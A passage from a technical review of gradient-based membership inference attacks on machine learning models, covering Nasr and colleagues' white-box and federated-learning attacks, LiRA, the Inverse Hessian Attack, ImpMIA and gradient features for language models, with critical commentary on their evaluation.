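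Two models are too few to settle that, and they differ in other ways, such as training accuracy. DenseNet classified all of its training images correctly, while ResNet misclassified 11% of its own, and those misclassified members would tend to have large gradients. The scale of the norms also differs between models. The plot for AlexNet extends to 3,000 and the other two only to 300, so an attacker can't use one threshold for every model.

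Even within AlexNet, the gap depended on the class. Nasr and colleagues compared classes whose average norms for members and non-members differed by 174, 860 and 1,788, and the attack worked better when the difference was larger. They found a similar pattern with the uncertainty of the model's predictions, which is expected if the norm and the uncertainty both reflect how well the model fits an example.

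Later layers leaked more than earlier ones. Attacks that used the gradient of a single AlexNet layer were right this often:

| Layer whose gradient the attacker used | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last | 75.1% |
| Second to last | 74.6% |
| Third to last | 73.5% |
| Fourth to last | 72.6% |
| All four together | 75.15% |

The decline is steady but small, and the gradients of the earlier layers add almost nothing to the last one. This makes the advantage over outputs hard to interpret. Anyone with the final probabilities, the correct label and the second-to-last layer's output can use the formula for the last layer's gradient to compute it exactly. The earlier attack on the outputs of AlexNet's last three layers used nearly all the same information, and it was right 74.6% of the time. For this model, the gradient may just put the information in a form that is easier for the attack network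 to learn from.

### Membership without labels

Nasr and colleagues also built an attack for someone who has a set of candidate examples but doesn't know which ones are members. Because there are no labels to train the encoder on, they attached a second network, a decoder, which learns to reconstruct five properties of each example from the encoder's single-number output: the loss, whether the model classified the example correctly, its confidence in the correct label, the uncertainty of its prediction, and the gradient norm. This trains the encoder to capture as much information about these properties as it can in that number.

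The attacker then discards the decoder, computes the number for every candidate, and splits the candidates into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm. Because each example has only one number, this amounts to choosing a threshold. The attacker labels the group with the smaller average gradient norm as members.

| Target model | Clustering attack | Attack trained on a shadow model | Supervised gradient attack |
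|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 75.0% | 70.5% | 75.1% |
| DenseNet | 71.2% | 64.2% | 74.3% |
| ResNet | 63.1% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| Texas100 | 66.3% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 | 71.0% | 68.2% | 73.4% |

The attack lost at most 3.1 points when it had no labels. This is probably the paper's strongest result for gradient norms, because the norm alone determines which group is which, and it did so correctly on all five models. The comparison with shadow models is less impressive, since Nasr and colleagues trained only one shadow model per target and later attacks use many.

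The clustering attack also depends on what fraction of the candidates are members. If half are members, membership may well be the main difference between the two clusters. If only one in a hundred is a member, the algorithm will more likely separate easy examples from hard ones, and the attacker will label every easy non-member as a member. The published tests don't cover this case.

### Watching a model change

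An attacker who sees a model at several points in its training can give the attack network all the versions at once. Nasr and colleagues first tried this with fine-tuning, where a developer trains a model on one dataset and then continues on another. They trained a model on 60% of the usual training set, fine-tuned it on the rest, and let the attacker see it before and after fine-tuning. For DenseNet, the attacker distinguished the original training data from non-members with 74.6% accuracy, and the fine-tuning data from non-members with 71.5% accuracy. Telling the two training sets apart was harder, with 63.3% accuracy.

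Federated learning gives an attacker many more versions of the model to observe. Several participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In every epoch, each participant downloads the current weights, trains on its own examples and uploads the result, and a central server averages the uploads. A curious server sees each participant's weights separately, whereas a curious participant sees only the averages and can at best learn that an example belongs to one of the others.

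The server inferred membership more accurately when it observed later stages of training. Its accuracy was 57.4% with five snapshots of AlexNet from the first 25 epochs and 85.1% with five from epochs 100 to 300. Nasr and colleagues suggest that this is because a model first learns the general features of its data and only later fits the outliers.

The attacks so far are passive, meaning that the attacker only observes. A server or participant can also interfere. In the active attack, it picks a target example $x$ and moves the weights in the direction that *raises* the loss on it:

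$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \gamma\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta, x),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent with the sign reversed, so it is called gradient ascent. The attacker sends out the altered weights and waits for the others to train. If someone has $x$ in their training set, their own gradient descent finds a large loss on it and pulls it down again. If nobody does, nothing pulls specifically on $x$, and repeating the attack each epoch drives its gradient norm higher and higher.

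Nasr and colleagues found that, on Purchase100, attacked members had gradient norms similar to those of other members, while attacked non-members had much higher norms than other non-members. The attack therefore creates a gap between members and non-members, whereas a passive attacker must rely on whatever gap already exists.

The attack still needs a model flexible enough that only training on $x$ itself will undo the attacker's change. In the one-weight model from earlier, the other training values would pull the weight back whether or not the target was among them. In a real network, a near-duplicate of $x$ in someone's data could have the same effect and make a non-member look like a member.

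The server has a further option, which is to isolate a participant by withholding everyone else's updates. The victim's model then fits its own data more closely. With four participants, the attacks were right this often:

| Target model | Server, passive | Server, ascent | Server, isolating | Server, both | Participant, passive | Participant, ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
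| DenseNet | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Texas100 | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Purchase100 | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

Ascent alone added between 2.9 and 4.5 points, less than the plots might suggest. Nasr and colleagues tested it on only 100 members and 100 non-members, which gives a single accuracy a standard error of 2 or 3 points. Each gain in the table is therefore weak evidence by itself, although all eight have the same sign. They also report training their attack networks for 100 epochs and keeping the version with the best test accuracy. If they chose that version using the same 200 examples, the selection would have inflated the measured accuracy of the active attacks more than that of the passive ones, which had thousands of test examples.

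A participant's view gets worse as more people join, because the average hides each of them. The passive participant's accuracy against AlexNet fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. (The same series has 76.7% for four participants, where the main results have 73.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Later work found that a passive attacker may not need gradients. According to the survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), Zari and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct label at each epoch and trained a classifier on the resulting series. Their attack beat that of Nasr and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with both AlexNet and DenseNet, but not on the Purchase data. Song and Mittal's confidence thresholds also fell short of the attack by Nasr and colleagues only on the Purchase data, so the gradients there may contain information about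 membership that the outputs don't.

The active attack is still a standard test for defences. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tests it against training methods that add noise to protect individual records. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a version with five ascent steps and exploits the attack's main weakness, which is that the attacker has to alter the model and so changes a checksum of the weights. G-Drift, a recent attack on language models, applies a similar ascent step to a model the attacker has downloaded, where nobody else would notice the change.

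### What balanced accuracy leaves out

All of these accuracies come from tests in which half the examples were members. An accuracy of 74.3% on such a test shows only that the true positive rate is 48.6 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. The attack might correctly flag 50% of members and wrongly flag 1.4% of non-members, or it might flag 98.6% of members and 50% of non-members. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, about 26% of the flagged examples would be members in the first case, and about 2% in the second. Nasr and colleagues plot true against false positive rates for a few AlexNet classes, but their main tables don't distinguish between these possibilities.

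Rezaei and Liu examined the false positives in their attempt to reproduce the CIFAR-100 results. Their attacks using confidence values had balanced accuracies of 74.0% for AlexNet, 61.7% for ResNet and 66.7% for DenseNet, close to the black-box results in the original paper. The attacks wrongly labeled 39%, 64% and 65% of non-members as members, respectively. They then varied the ratio of members to non-members in the ResNet test set without changing the attack. With five members for every non-member, 87% of the examples labeled as members were members. This fell to 58% with equal numbers and 21% with five non-members for every member.

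Nasr and colleagues trained their attack in a way that makes this problem more likely. Every batch was half members and half non-members, and the training penalised false positives and false negatives equally. Jebreel and colleagues warn that optimising an attack for accuracy can inflate its false positive rate. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead let the attacker choose a threshold to suit the goal. They judged attacks by how many of the records labelled as members really were members, as a share of all records given that label, when members are rare.

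Choosing that threshold is also difficult. An attacker without membership labels for the target has to set it using shadow models, and it may not transfer. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested the likelihood-ratio attack this way, with members making up 10% of candidates or fewer. The false positive rate on the target differed from the intended rate, and the attack's positive predictions were often too unreliable to support a confident claim about any one person.

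Nasr later joined Carlini and colleagues in calling balanced accuracy "inherently inadequate", partly because it counts a missed member and a false accusation as equally bad. The plain gradient norm has done poorly in later tests at low false positive rates. In *ImpMIA*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) couldn't obtain the original attack's code, so they scored CIFAR-100 images by gradient norm alone, in a pool that included images from other datasets. The AUC was 0.93, but at a false positive rate of 0.01% the norm identified only one member in a thousand.

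## Whether gradients reveal more than the loss

A gradient contains far more numbers than a loss, but the extra numbers help an attacker only if they depend on membership. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved in *White-box vs Black-box* that, under certain assumptions, the extra numbers don't depend on membership, so an attacker who has the weights can do no better than one who sees only losses. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) replied in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that ordinary training violates those assumptions. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that gradients can reveal more than the loss, but that most of the extra information is in their direction, which a norm discards.

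### A proof that the loss is enough

Training is partly random, so the same training set can produce many different sets of weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that the probability of ending up with weights $\theta$ depends only on the total loss over the training set:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{training set}) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{members}} \ell(\theta, x_i)\Big).$$

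Weights with a low total loss are the most likely. The constant $T$, called the temperature, sets how random training is. At a low temperature, training almost always ends close to the minimum.

Suppose the attacker knows every other training example and wants to know whether $x$ was in the training set too. The attacker compares how likely the observed weights are with $x$ in the training set and without it. Each of the other examples contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so those factors cancel in the ratio. The only remaining factor that depends on the weights is $\exp(-\ell(\theta,x)/T)$. There is also a constant, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 in both cases. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore

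$$s(x) = \frac{\tau(x)-\ell(\theta,x)}{T}, \qquad \tau(x) = -T\log \mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[e^{-\ell(\theta',x)/T}\big],$$

where $\theta'$ stands for the weights of a model trained without $x$. The threshold $\tau(x)$ is roughly the loss that $x$ would typically have under such a model. If the actual loss is below $\tau(x)$, then $x$ is more likely to be a member than it was before the attacker looked at the model. The gradient doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. An attacker who doesn't know the other training examples has to average over the possibilities.

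The one-weight model from earlier shows how the threshold works. Training on 1, 2 and 6 gave it a weight of 3. At a low temperature, the threshold for 6 is 6.75, which is high because a model trained only on 1 and 2 would predict 6 badly. The actual loss of 4.5 is below this threshold, so the attacker correctly concludes that 6 is a member. The non-member 3 has a loss of zero, but its threshold is also almost zero because a model trained on 1, 2 and 6 predicts 3 anyway. The attacker therefore rightly infers almost nothing about whether 3 is a member. An attacker who used one threshold for all examples would judge 3 more likely to be a member than 6.

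The theorem requires the right threshold $\tau(x)$ for each example, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so it doesn't show that the simple loss attack is as good as a gradient attack. An attacker with a poor estimate of $\tau(x)$ could still benefit from gradients if they give some indication of how difficult the example is.

### A score that uses the gradient's direction

Sablayrolles and colleagues also derived an attack that does use gradients. They approximate the distribution of the weights by a bell curve around the minimum. The attacker trains a reference model, with weights $\theta_0$, on separate data and computes

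$$s_{\text{Taylor}}(x) = -(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_0,x).$$

The difference $\theta-\theta_0$ is the displacement from the reference model to the target. Training on $x$ would move the weights against the gradient on $x$, so the score is positive if the target lies in that direction from the reference model.

A gradient norm can't replace this score because it ignores the gradient's direction. Suppose a model has two weights and the displacement is (−0.3, 0.4). Gradients of (3, −4), (4, 3) and (−3, 4) all have an L2 norm of 5, but their scores are 2.5, 0 and −2.5. The first score is evidence for membership, the second is not evidence either way, and the third is evidence against membership.

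They tested the score on a logistic regression that distinguishes trucks from boats in CIFAR-10, using features from a network trained on other images. Half of the $n$ images were members, and they trained the reference model on a further $n/2$ images. Each figure is an average over 100 runs, using the best threshold in hindsight.

| Images ($n$) | Loss threshold | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.4% | 57.0% |
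| 1,000 | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| 2,000 | 51.7% | 53.0% |
| 4,000 | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| 6,000 | 51.0% | 51.8% |

The Taylor score beat the loss attack every time, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem, because the loss attack had no reference model and used the same threshold for every image. To a first approximation, the Taylor score is $\ell(\theta_0,x)-\ell(\theta,x)$, the amount by which the loss on $x$ is lower under the target than under the reference model. Anyone with access to the two losses can compute this difference without a gradient. The paper doesn't report how well the difference works on the logistic regression, so the whole gain may come from having a reference model.

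Sablayrolles and colleagues point out that the Taylor score also fails for neural networks. Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, for example because their internal units are in a different order. The displacement between their weights is then meaningless, although their losses can still be compared.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Sablayrolles and colleagues trained 30 reference models to estimate each example's threshold for a small neural network. This raised their attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 77.1% to 77.6%. Carlini and colleagues found that per-example thresholds make a much bigger difference at low false positive rates. On their own CIFAR-10 model, the thresholds raised the true positive rate from zero to 1.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though balanced accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.3%.

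They built on this to make the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which has become the standard strong black-box attack. The attacker:

1. trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of examples, so that about half of the models have trained on any given example;
2. records the probability $p$ that each reference model gives to the example's correct label, and converts it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1;
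3. fits one bell curve to the values from models that trained on the example and another to the values from models that didn't;
4. computes the same value for the target model and divides the height of the "trained" curve at that point by the height of the "untrained" curve.

Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 99.3% on each of two photos, so its loss on them is identical and both have a converted value of 5. For an unusual photo, the curves might be centred on 6 for models that trained on it and 2 for models that didn't, each with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy photo, with curves centred on 6 and 5.8 and the same standard deviation, the ratio is 0.84.

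With 256 reference models and an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, where the loss attack again found none. The gain was smaller for a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 epochs on Wikipedia text, where LiRA found 1.4% of members and the loss attack found 0.1%.

Carlini and colleagues gave the attacker gradient norms. This raised the AUC for both LiRA and an attack with a single threshold, but they saw no improvement over using the model's confidence alone at low false positive rates. They describe the test in one paragraph and a plot and don't specify which norm they used, so the size of the AUC gain is hard to judge.

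This comparison is more informative than most because LiRA already adjusts for each example's difficulty. The higher AUC suggests that gradient norms contain information LiRA's loss curves miss, although the norms may only compensate for errors in fitting those curves.

Loss-only attacks have continued to improve. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, built one directly on the 2019 theorem, and it matched or beat LiRA with much less computation. They also proved that, with a particular setting, their attack ranks examples identically to RMIA, another leading black-box attack that other researchers had derived differently. This is good evidence that the theorem is a useful guide to designing attacks, but it doesn't establish that the weights add no information beyond the loss.

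### Why ordinary training breaks the proof

Suri and colleagues object to the assumed distribution of the weights. The training method stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics produces that distribution, but it does so by adding carefully designed random noise at every step and shrinking the step size towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes substantial steps, stops after a finite number of them, and gets all its noise from the random choice of batches.

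Near a minimum $\theta^*$, the loss rises quickly in some directions and slowly in others. Under the distribution that Sablayrolles and colleagues assume, the probability of ending at weights $\theta$ depends only on the loss, so the weights vary more in the flat directions than in the steep ones. In stochastic gradient descent, however, the noise from batches is larger in the steep directions. For small steps, this noise roughly cancels the effect of the steeper loss, and the weights vary about equally in every direction. The probability of ending at $\theta$ then depends mainly on its Euclidean distance from $\theta^*$.

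The best attack therefore has to compare how far the target's weights are from the minimum that training would approach with $x$ in the training set and from the minimum it would approach without $x$. The attacker can't calculate either distance from the loss alone, but can estimate both from gradients and the Hessian.

In the one-weight model, suppose the attacker knows that 1 and 2 are members and wants to test 6. The loss is minimized at a weight of 1.5 without 6 and at 3 with it. The model's weight is 3, so 6 is a member. The attacker can then test 5 in the same way. With 1, 2 and 6 as known members, the loss is minimized at 3 without 5 and at 3.5 with it, so 5 is not a member. Gradient norms would wrongly make 5 look more like a member than 6, because the gradient has size 2 on 5 and 3 on 6.

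For a real network, let $g$ be the gradient on $x$, $G$ the sum of the gradients on all the other training examples divided by $n$, and $H$ the Hessian of the average training loss. Adding $x$ to the training set moves the minimum by approximately $-H^{-1}g/n$. If training uses no penalty on large weights, the score of Suri and colleagues is

$$\frac{\ell(\theta,x)}{1+\mu}-\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{1}{n}\big\|H^{-1}g\big\|_2^2+2\,\big(H^{-1}G\big)\cdot\big(H^{-1}g\big)\right),$$

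where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the momentum, a setting that carries part of each step over into the next. The squared norm measures how far $x$ would shift the minimum, and the dot product measures whether the target's weights lie on the side that $x$ would pull them to. The loss enters with an unexpected sign, since a higher loss raises the score. It is a correction for the finite step size, and Suri and colleagues argue, without a rigorous proof, that the other terms normally outweigh it.

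This derivation is also idealised. It assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum, that training has gone on long enough for the scatter of the weights to settle, and that removing one example leaves the Hessian and the lowest achievable loss unchanged. It also requires each example's loss to be close to the average, which is a strange assumption for a theory of membership inference, and it excludes models whose training loss reaches exactly zero. So the paper shows that the 2019 theorem doesn't cover ordinary training, but it doesn't give a formula for the best attack on real networks. Suri and colleagues also say they don't know how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one.

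### The Inverse Hessian Attack

Suri and colleagues turned their score into the Inverse Hessian Attack. The attacker computes the Hessian on the training data, averages the gradients of the known members, then calculates the score for each candidate. Many of the Hessian's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its main directions) were close to zero or slightly negative, so inverting it would have produced enormous or nonsensical values. To avoid this, they added 0.2 to every eigenvalue, a technique called damping.

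The attack needs no reference models, but the attacker has to know every training example except the one in question, as well as the learning rate, momentum and weight penalty. A developer auditing its own model would know all this, though an outsider would not, and Suri and colleagues present the method as a tool for audits.

They tested it on very small models: a network with 32 hidden units on Purchase-100 (the same shopping data that Nasr and colleagues used), a linear model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, and a network with six hidden units on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. LiRA used 127 reference models for each target.

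| Attack | Purchase-100: AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Odd/even digits: AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | FashionMNIST: AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.531 | 0.00% | 0.500 | 0.09% | 0.507 | 0.10% |
| Self-influence | 0.531 | 0.10% | 0.500 | 0.10% | 0.507 | 0.10% |
| LiRA | 0.644 | 0.98% | 0.568 | 0.63% | 0.578 | 0.63% |
| Inverse Hessian | 0.703 | 7.52% | 0.542 | 0.51% | 0.594 | 0.89% |

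The new attack did far better than LiRA on the shopping data and slightly worse on the digits. On the clothing data, the two attacks' AUCs were too close to tell which was better. The result on the digits fits the theory poorly, because Suri and colleagues chose the digit model to satisfy the theory's assumption of a quadratic loss.

Self-influence, the only earlier white-box attack in the comparison, did no better than the loss. Suri and colleagues also say that their attack outperforms the one by Nasr and colleagues, which may well be true, but nobody has shown it directly. They didn't run the Nasr attack because they reasoned that LiRA had already beaten it. But Carlini and colleagues didn't include that attack in their table comparing LiRA with earlier attacks, and their white-box test used only gradient norms.

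Knowing the rest of the training set could explain the attack's success better than access to the weights does. To check, Suri and colleagues gave a loss-based attack the same knowledge, by training 100 reference models for each candidate on all the other training examples. On a smaller version of the shopping data, this attack had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the Inverse Hessian Attack. So the weights do seem to help. But the attack also depends heavily on complete knowledge of the other members:

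| Share of the other members known | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 19.09% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 4.17% |
| 80% | 0.692 | 1.59% |
| 60% | 0.638 | 0.86% |
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.11% |

The plain loss attack had an AUC of 0.589 on this model, so an attacker who knew only 20% of the other members would have done better using the loss alone than using the weights.

The attack was also sensitive to damping. Against a deeper network on the same data, its AUC was 0.691, below LiRA's 0.843. After seeing this, Suri and colleagues raised the damping from 0.2 to 0.5, and the AUC rose to 0.768. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% rose from 0.16% to 12.12%, above LiRA's 9.09%. They don't know how to choose the damping before an audit, when there is no result to tune it against.

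The size of the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights. With 600 inputs, 32 hidden units and 100 outputs, the Purchase-100 network has about 22,500 weights, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries. Computing it took 43 minutes, less than the 192 minutes needed to train LiRA's reference models. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have a billion billion entries and take up about four million terabytes. An approximate method called conjugate gradients avoids storing the Hessian and gave almost identical results, but even on the small Purchase-100 network it took 85 seconds per example, compared with 0.004 seconds to compute a loss.

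### What a plain norm leaves out

The score of Suri and colleagues includes the squared norm of $H^{-1}g$, the gradient divided by the curvature in each direction. This norm can rank examples quite differently from the plain gradient norm. Suppose a model has two weights, and the curvature is 100 along one and 1 along the other.

| Gradient | Plain L2 norm | Self-influence, $g^{\top}H^{-1}g$ | Squared norm of $H^{-1}g$ |
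|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The example with gradient (10, 0) has a plain gradient norm ten times larger than the other example's. But its gradient points in the steep direction, where a small movement of the weights would cancel it, so training on it would shift the minimum less than training on the other example. The plain norm agrees with the curvature-weighted norm only if the curvature is about the same in every direction.

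Self-influence estimates how much an example's own loss would fall if that example counted slightly more in training. It weights the gradient by curvature once instead of twice. Cohen and Giryes proposed it as a membership signal in 2024. According to Golbari and colleagues, the attack labels an example a member if the model classifies it correctly and its self-influence is close to zero, with cut-offs set on 500 labelled examples. The derivation of the Taylor score originally included minus half the self-influence, computed on the reference model, but Sablayrolles and colleagues dropped that term because it shrinks faster than the rest as the training set grows.

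Weighting an example's gradient by curvature doesn't by itself make it more revealing. In least squares, self-influence is the squared residual multiplied by a measure of how unusual the example's features are. Members and non-members can both have unusual features, so multiplying by this measure can add as much noise as information. Suri and colleagues tested self-influence on three models, and its AUC matched that of the loss to three decimal places on each. They had dropped the original attack's cut-offs and its requirement of a correct classification, so their result applies to the score, not the complete attack.

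They also tested the parts of their own score separately, on the smaller version of the shopping data:

| Score | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.589 | 0.00% |
| Squared norm of $H^{-1}g$ | 0.591 | 0.09% |
| Dot product with the other members' gradients | 0.704 | 0.70% |
| Squared norm and dot product | 0.779 | 16.65% |
| Both, plus the loss | 0.791 | 19.00% |

This is some of the best evidence on what gradients add. Even after correction for curvature, the size of the gradient was no more informative than the loss. The improvement came from comparing the direction of one example's gradient with the gradients of the other members. The squared norm became very useful when combined with the dot product, because the attacker needs both to determine which of the two minima is closer.

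### Gradient norms against image classifiers

Attackers rarely have a Hessian or a nearly complete list of members, so most tests use simpler measurements. Rezaei and Liu used seven gradient statistics: the three usual norms, the smallest absolute value, the mean, the skewness (how lopsided the values are) and the kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate). They computed all seven for the weight gradient and for the gradient with respect to the input pixels, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the image.

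The results for correctly classified images, set beside those of their attack on the model's confidence values, are:

| Target model | Confidence: accuracy | FPR | Weight gradient: accuracy | FPR | Input gradient: accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 50.5% | 92% | 51.9% | 41% | 51.8% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 51.8% | 92% | 52.8% | 22% | 49.9% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 54.0% | 81% | 54.9% | 16% | 54.4% | 13% |
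| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 55.1% | 83% | 57.7% | 31% | 56.7% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 54.0% | 84% | 53.0% | 38% | 54.3% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 60.6% | 77% | 69.7% | 8% | 70.2% | 6% |

The gradient attacks had much lower false positive rates than the confidence attacks, but that alone doesn't make them better. An attack with 52% accuracy is nearly useless at any threshold, and the confidence attacks had thresholds at which they classified almost every image as a member. Rezaei and Liu note that they could have lowered the confidence attacks' false positive rates by giving up some accuracy. The attacks also used different kinds of classifier.

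The CIFAR-100 DenseNet is the one clear exception. If the accuracy is balanced accuracy, the weight-gradient attack found about 47% of members at a false positive rate of 8%. Nasr and colleagues also reported a sizeable gain from gradients on this model, among others, but a better black-box attack then almost matched that gain. Rezaei and Liu didn't compare their gradient statistics with such an attack.

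For this model, the gradient with respect to the pixels worked as well as the gradient with respect to the weights. Backpropagation computes both from the same prediction error, so the advantage may have little to do with the weights themselves. Gradient statistics might distinguish between correctly classified images even when the model's confidence in each rounds to 100%. The paper doesn't investigate the cause, so this explanation is only a guess.

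Rezaei and Liu's results are less clear for misclassified images. Weight gradients did better than confidence values on four models, worse on three, and equally well on two. The two ties mean little, because those models had misclassified no more than ten of their training images. These results don't support Rezaei and Liu's conclusion that gradients leak less than confidence values for misclassified images.

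In a more recent comparison, Golbari and colleagues ranked the candidates by gradient norm within each layer of a ResNet-18, then averaged the ranks over the layers. They also tried the gradient of the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Their own attack, ImpMIA, uses the same margin gradients but keeps their directions.

ImpMIA relies on a theory about how networks behave if training continues after they have classified every training example correctly. For certain networks, the weights tend towards a weighted sum of the margin gradients on the training examples:

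$$\theta \approx \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{members}} \lambda_i\, g_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

The attacker knows $\theta$ and can compute $g_i$ for every candidate. They then search for the coefficients $\lambda_i$ that best reproduce the direction of the weights, working on blocks of about 150,000 weights at a time, and label the candidates with the largest coefficients as members. Non-members shouldn't be needed in the sum, so their coefficients should be small. Members far from the decision boundary should also have small coefficients, so the attack will miss many of them.

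Each target had trained on 25,000 images, and the attacker had a pool of 80,000 candidates that included those 25,000. The attacker didn't know the training settings, so LiRA had to use reference models trained with the wrong settings. The TPR columns are for an FPR of 0.01%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: AUC | TPR | CIFAR-100: AUC | TPR | CINIC-10: AUC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.76 | 0.02% | 0.89 | 0.01% | 0.83 | 0.01% |
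| Norm of the loss gradient | 0.81 | 0.11% | 0.93 | 0.10% | 0.85 | 0.09% |
| Norm of the margin gradient | 0.72 | 0.02% | 0.81 | 0.02% | 0.77 | 0.03% |
| Self-influence (adapted) | 0.80 | 0.05% | 0.92 | 0.01% | 0.85 | 0.01% |
| LiRA | 0.80 | 0.55% | 0.96 | 7.90% | 0.88 | 2.27% |
| ImpMIA | 0.81 | 2.76% | 0.95 | 14.86% | 0.87 | 5.32% |

The high AUCs can't show how well gradient norms detect membership, because 50,000 of the 55,000 non-members came from a different dataset from the members. An attack could do well by detecting which dataset an image came from. The comparison between attacks is more informative because they were all tested on the same pool, although some may have benefited from the mismatch more than others.

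Thresholding the norm of the loss gradient gave a higher AUC than thresholding the loss on all three datasets, as Carlini and colleagues had found on their own models. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it also identified five to ten times as many members, though still only about one in a thousand. LiRA identified far more, even with badly matched reference models. So the earlier finding that gradient norms add little at low false positive rates still holds reasonably well.

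The most useful comparison is between the margin-gradient norm and ImpMIA, because both use the same gradients. On CIFAR-10, the norm detected 0.02% of members and ImpMIA detected 2.76%. ImpMIA also adjusts its scores after solving for the coefficients, but Golbari and colleagues found that it still detected more than 2.5% of members without those adjustments. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore come from using the gradients' directions and considering the candidates together.

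ImpMIA's results don't show whether white-box attacks are better in general. When Golbari and colleagues gave the attacker the correct training settings and a matched pool of CINIC-10 images, LiRA found 7.59% of members at an FPR of 0.01%, while ImpMIA found 3.67%. ImpMIA's advantage also depends on having most of the training set among the candidates. When the CIFAR-10 pool included only 10% of the training set, ImpMIA found 3.01% of members at an FPR of 0.1% and LiRA found 2.98%, and LiRA had the higher AUC.

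## Turning billions of gradient values into usable features

A language model with seven billion parameters has seven billion gradient values for every text. At two bytes each, they take up 14 gigabytes, so the gradients of 20,000 labelled texts would fill 280 terabytes. Overfitting is a worse problem than storage. A classifier with seven billion inputs and 20,000 training texts can almost always find some combination of inputs that separates the texts labelled as members from those labelled as non-members, even if the labels are random, and that combination would be useless on new texts. Attackers therefore reduce the gradient to a much shorter list of numbers before training a classifier, which can only learn from the information that remains.

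### One norm per layer

Wang and colleagues compute the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of each layer's gradient, the whole gradient, and the gradient with respect to the input embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the input tokens. For Pythia, a series of open language models trained on the Pile, they count roughly 450 features for the model with 70 million parameters and 1,170 for the one with 6.9 billion. For the larger model, this is a reduction by a factor of about six million.

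A "layer" here is a single weight matrix or vector. The 6.9-billion-parameter model has 388 layers, which gives 3 × (388 + 2) = 1,170 features. The same formula gives 234 features for the 70-million model and 450 for the 160-million model, the next size up, so the lower reported figure is probably a mistake.

Layer-wise norms show which layers have large gradients. Comparing a layer's three norms also shows whether a few entries dominate its gradient. The norms discard the signs and positions of the entries, which could be a serious drawback, because in experiments by Suri and colleagues, most of what gradients added to the loss as a membership signal came from their direction.

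Wang and colleagues also divided the gradient into 2,000 equal-sized blocks, ignoring layer boundaries, and took the norm of each block. On the 1-billion-parameter model, these norms gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.79 for layer-wise norms, so following the layer boundaries seems to help.

### Computing a norm from pairs of tokens

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a weight matrix. Let $a_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$, and $b_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there. Backpropagation produces both anyway. The weight gradient is a sum with one term per token, and its squared L2 norm is a sum over pairs of tokens:

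$$G=\sum_t b_t a_t^{\top}, \qquad \|G\|_2^2=\sum_s\sum_t (a_s\cdot a_t)(b_s\cdot b_t).$$

The second formula holds because multiplying the matching entries of $b_s a_s^{\top}$ and $b_t a_t^{\top}$ and summing the products gives $(a_s\cdot a_t)(b_s\cdot b_t)$. With a single token, it reduces to the earlier rule for a classifier's last layer, where the norm is the length of the error times the length of the input.

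In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) extended Goodfellow's earlier version of this trick to text. They needed it for a kind of private training that scales down any per-example gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. They called the method "ghost clipping" because it never forms the per-example gradients.

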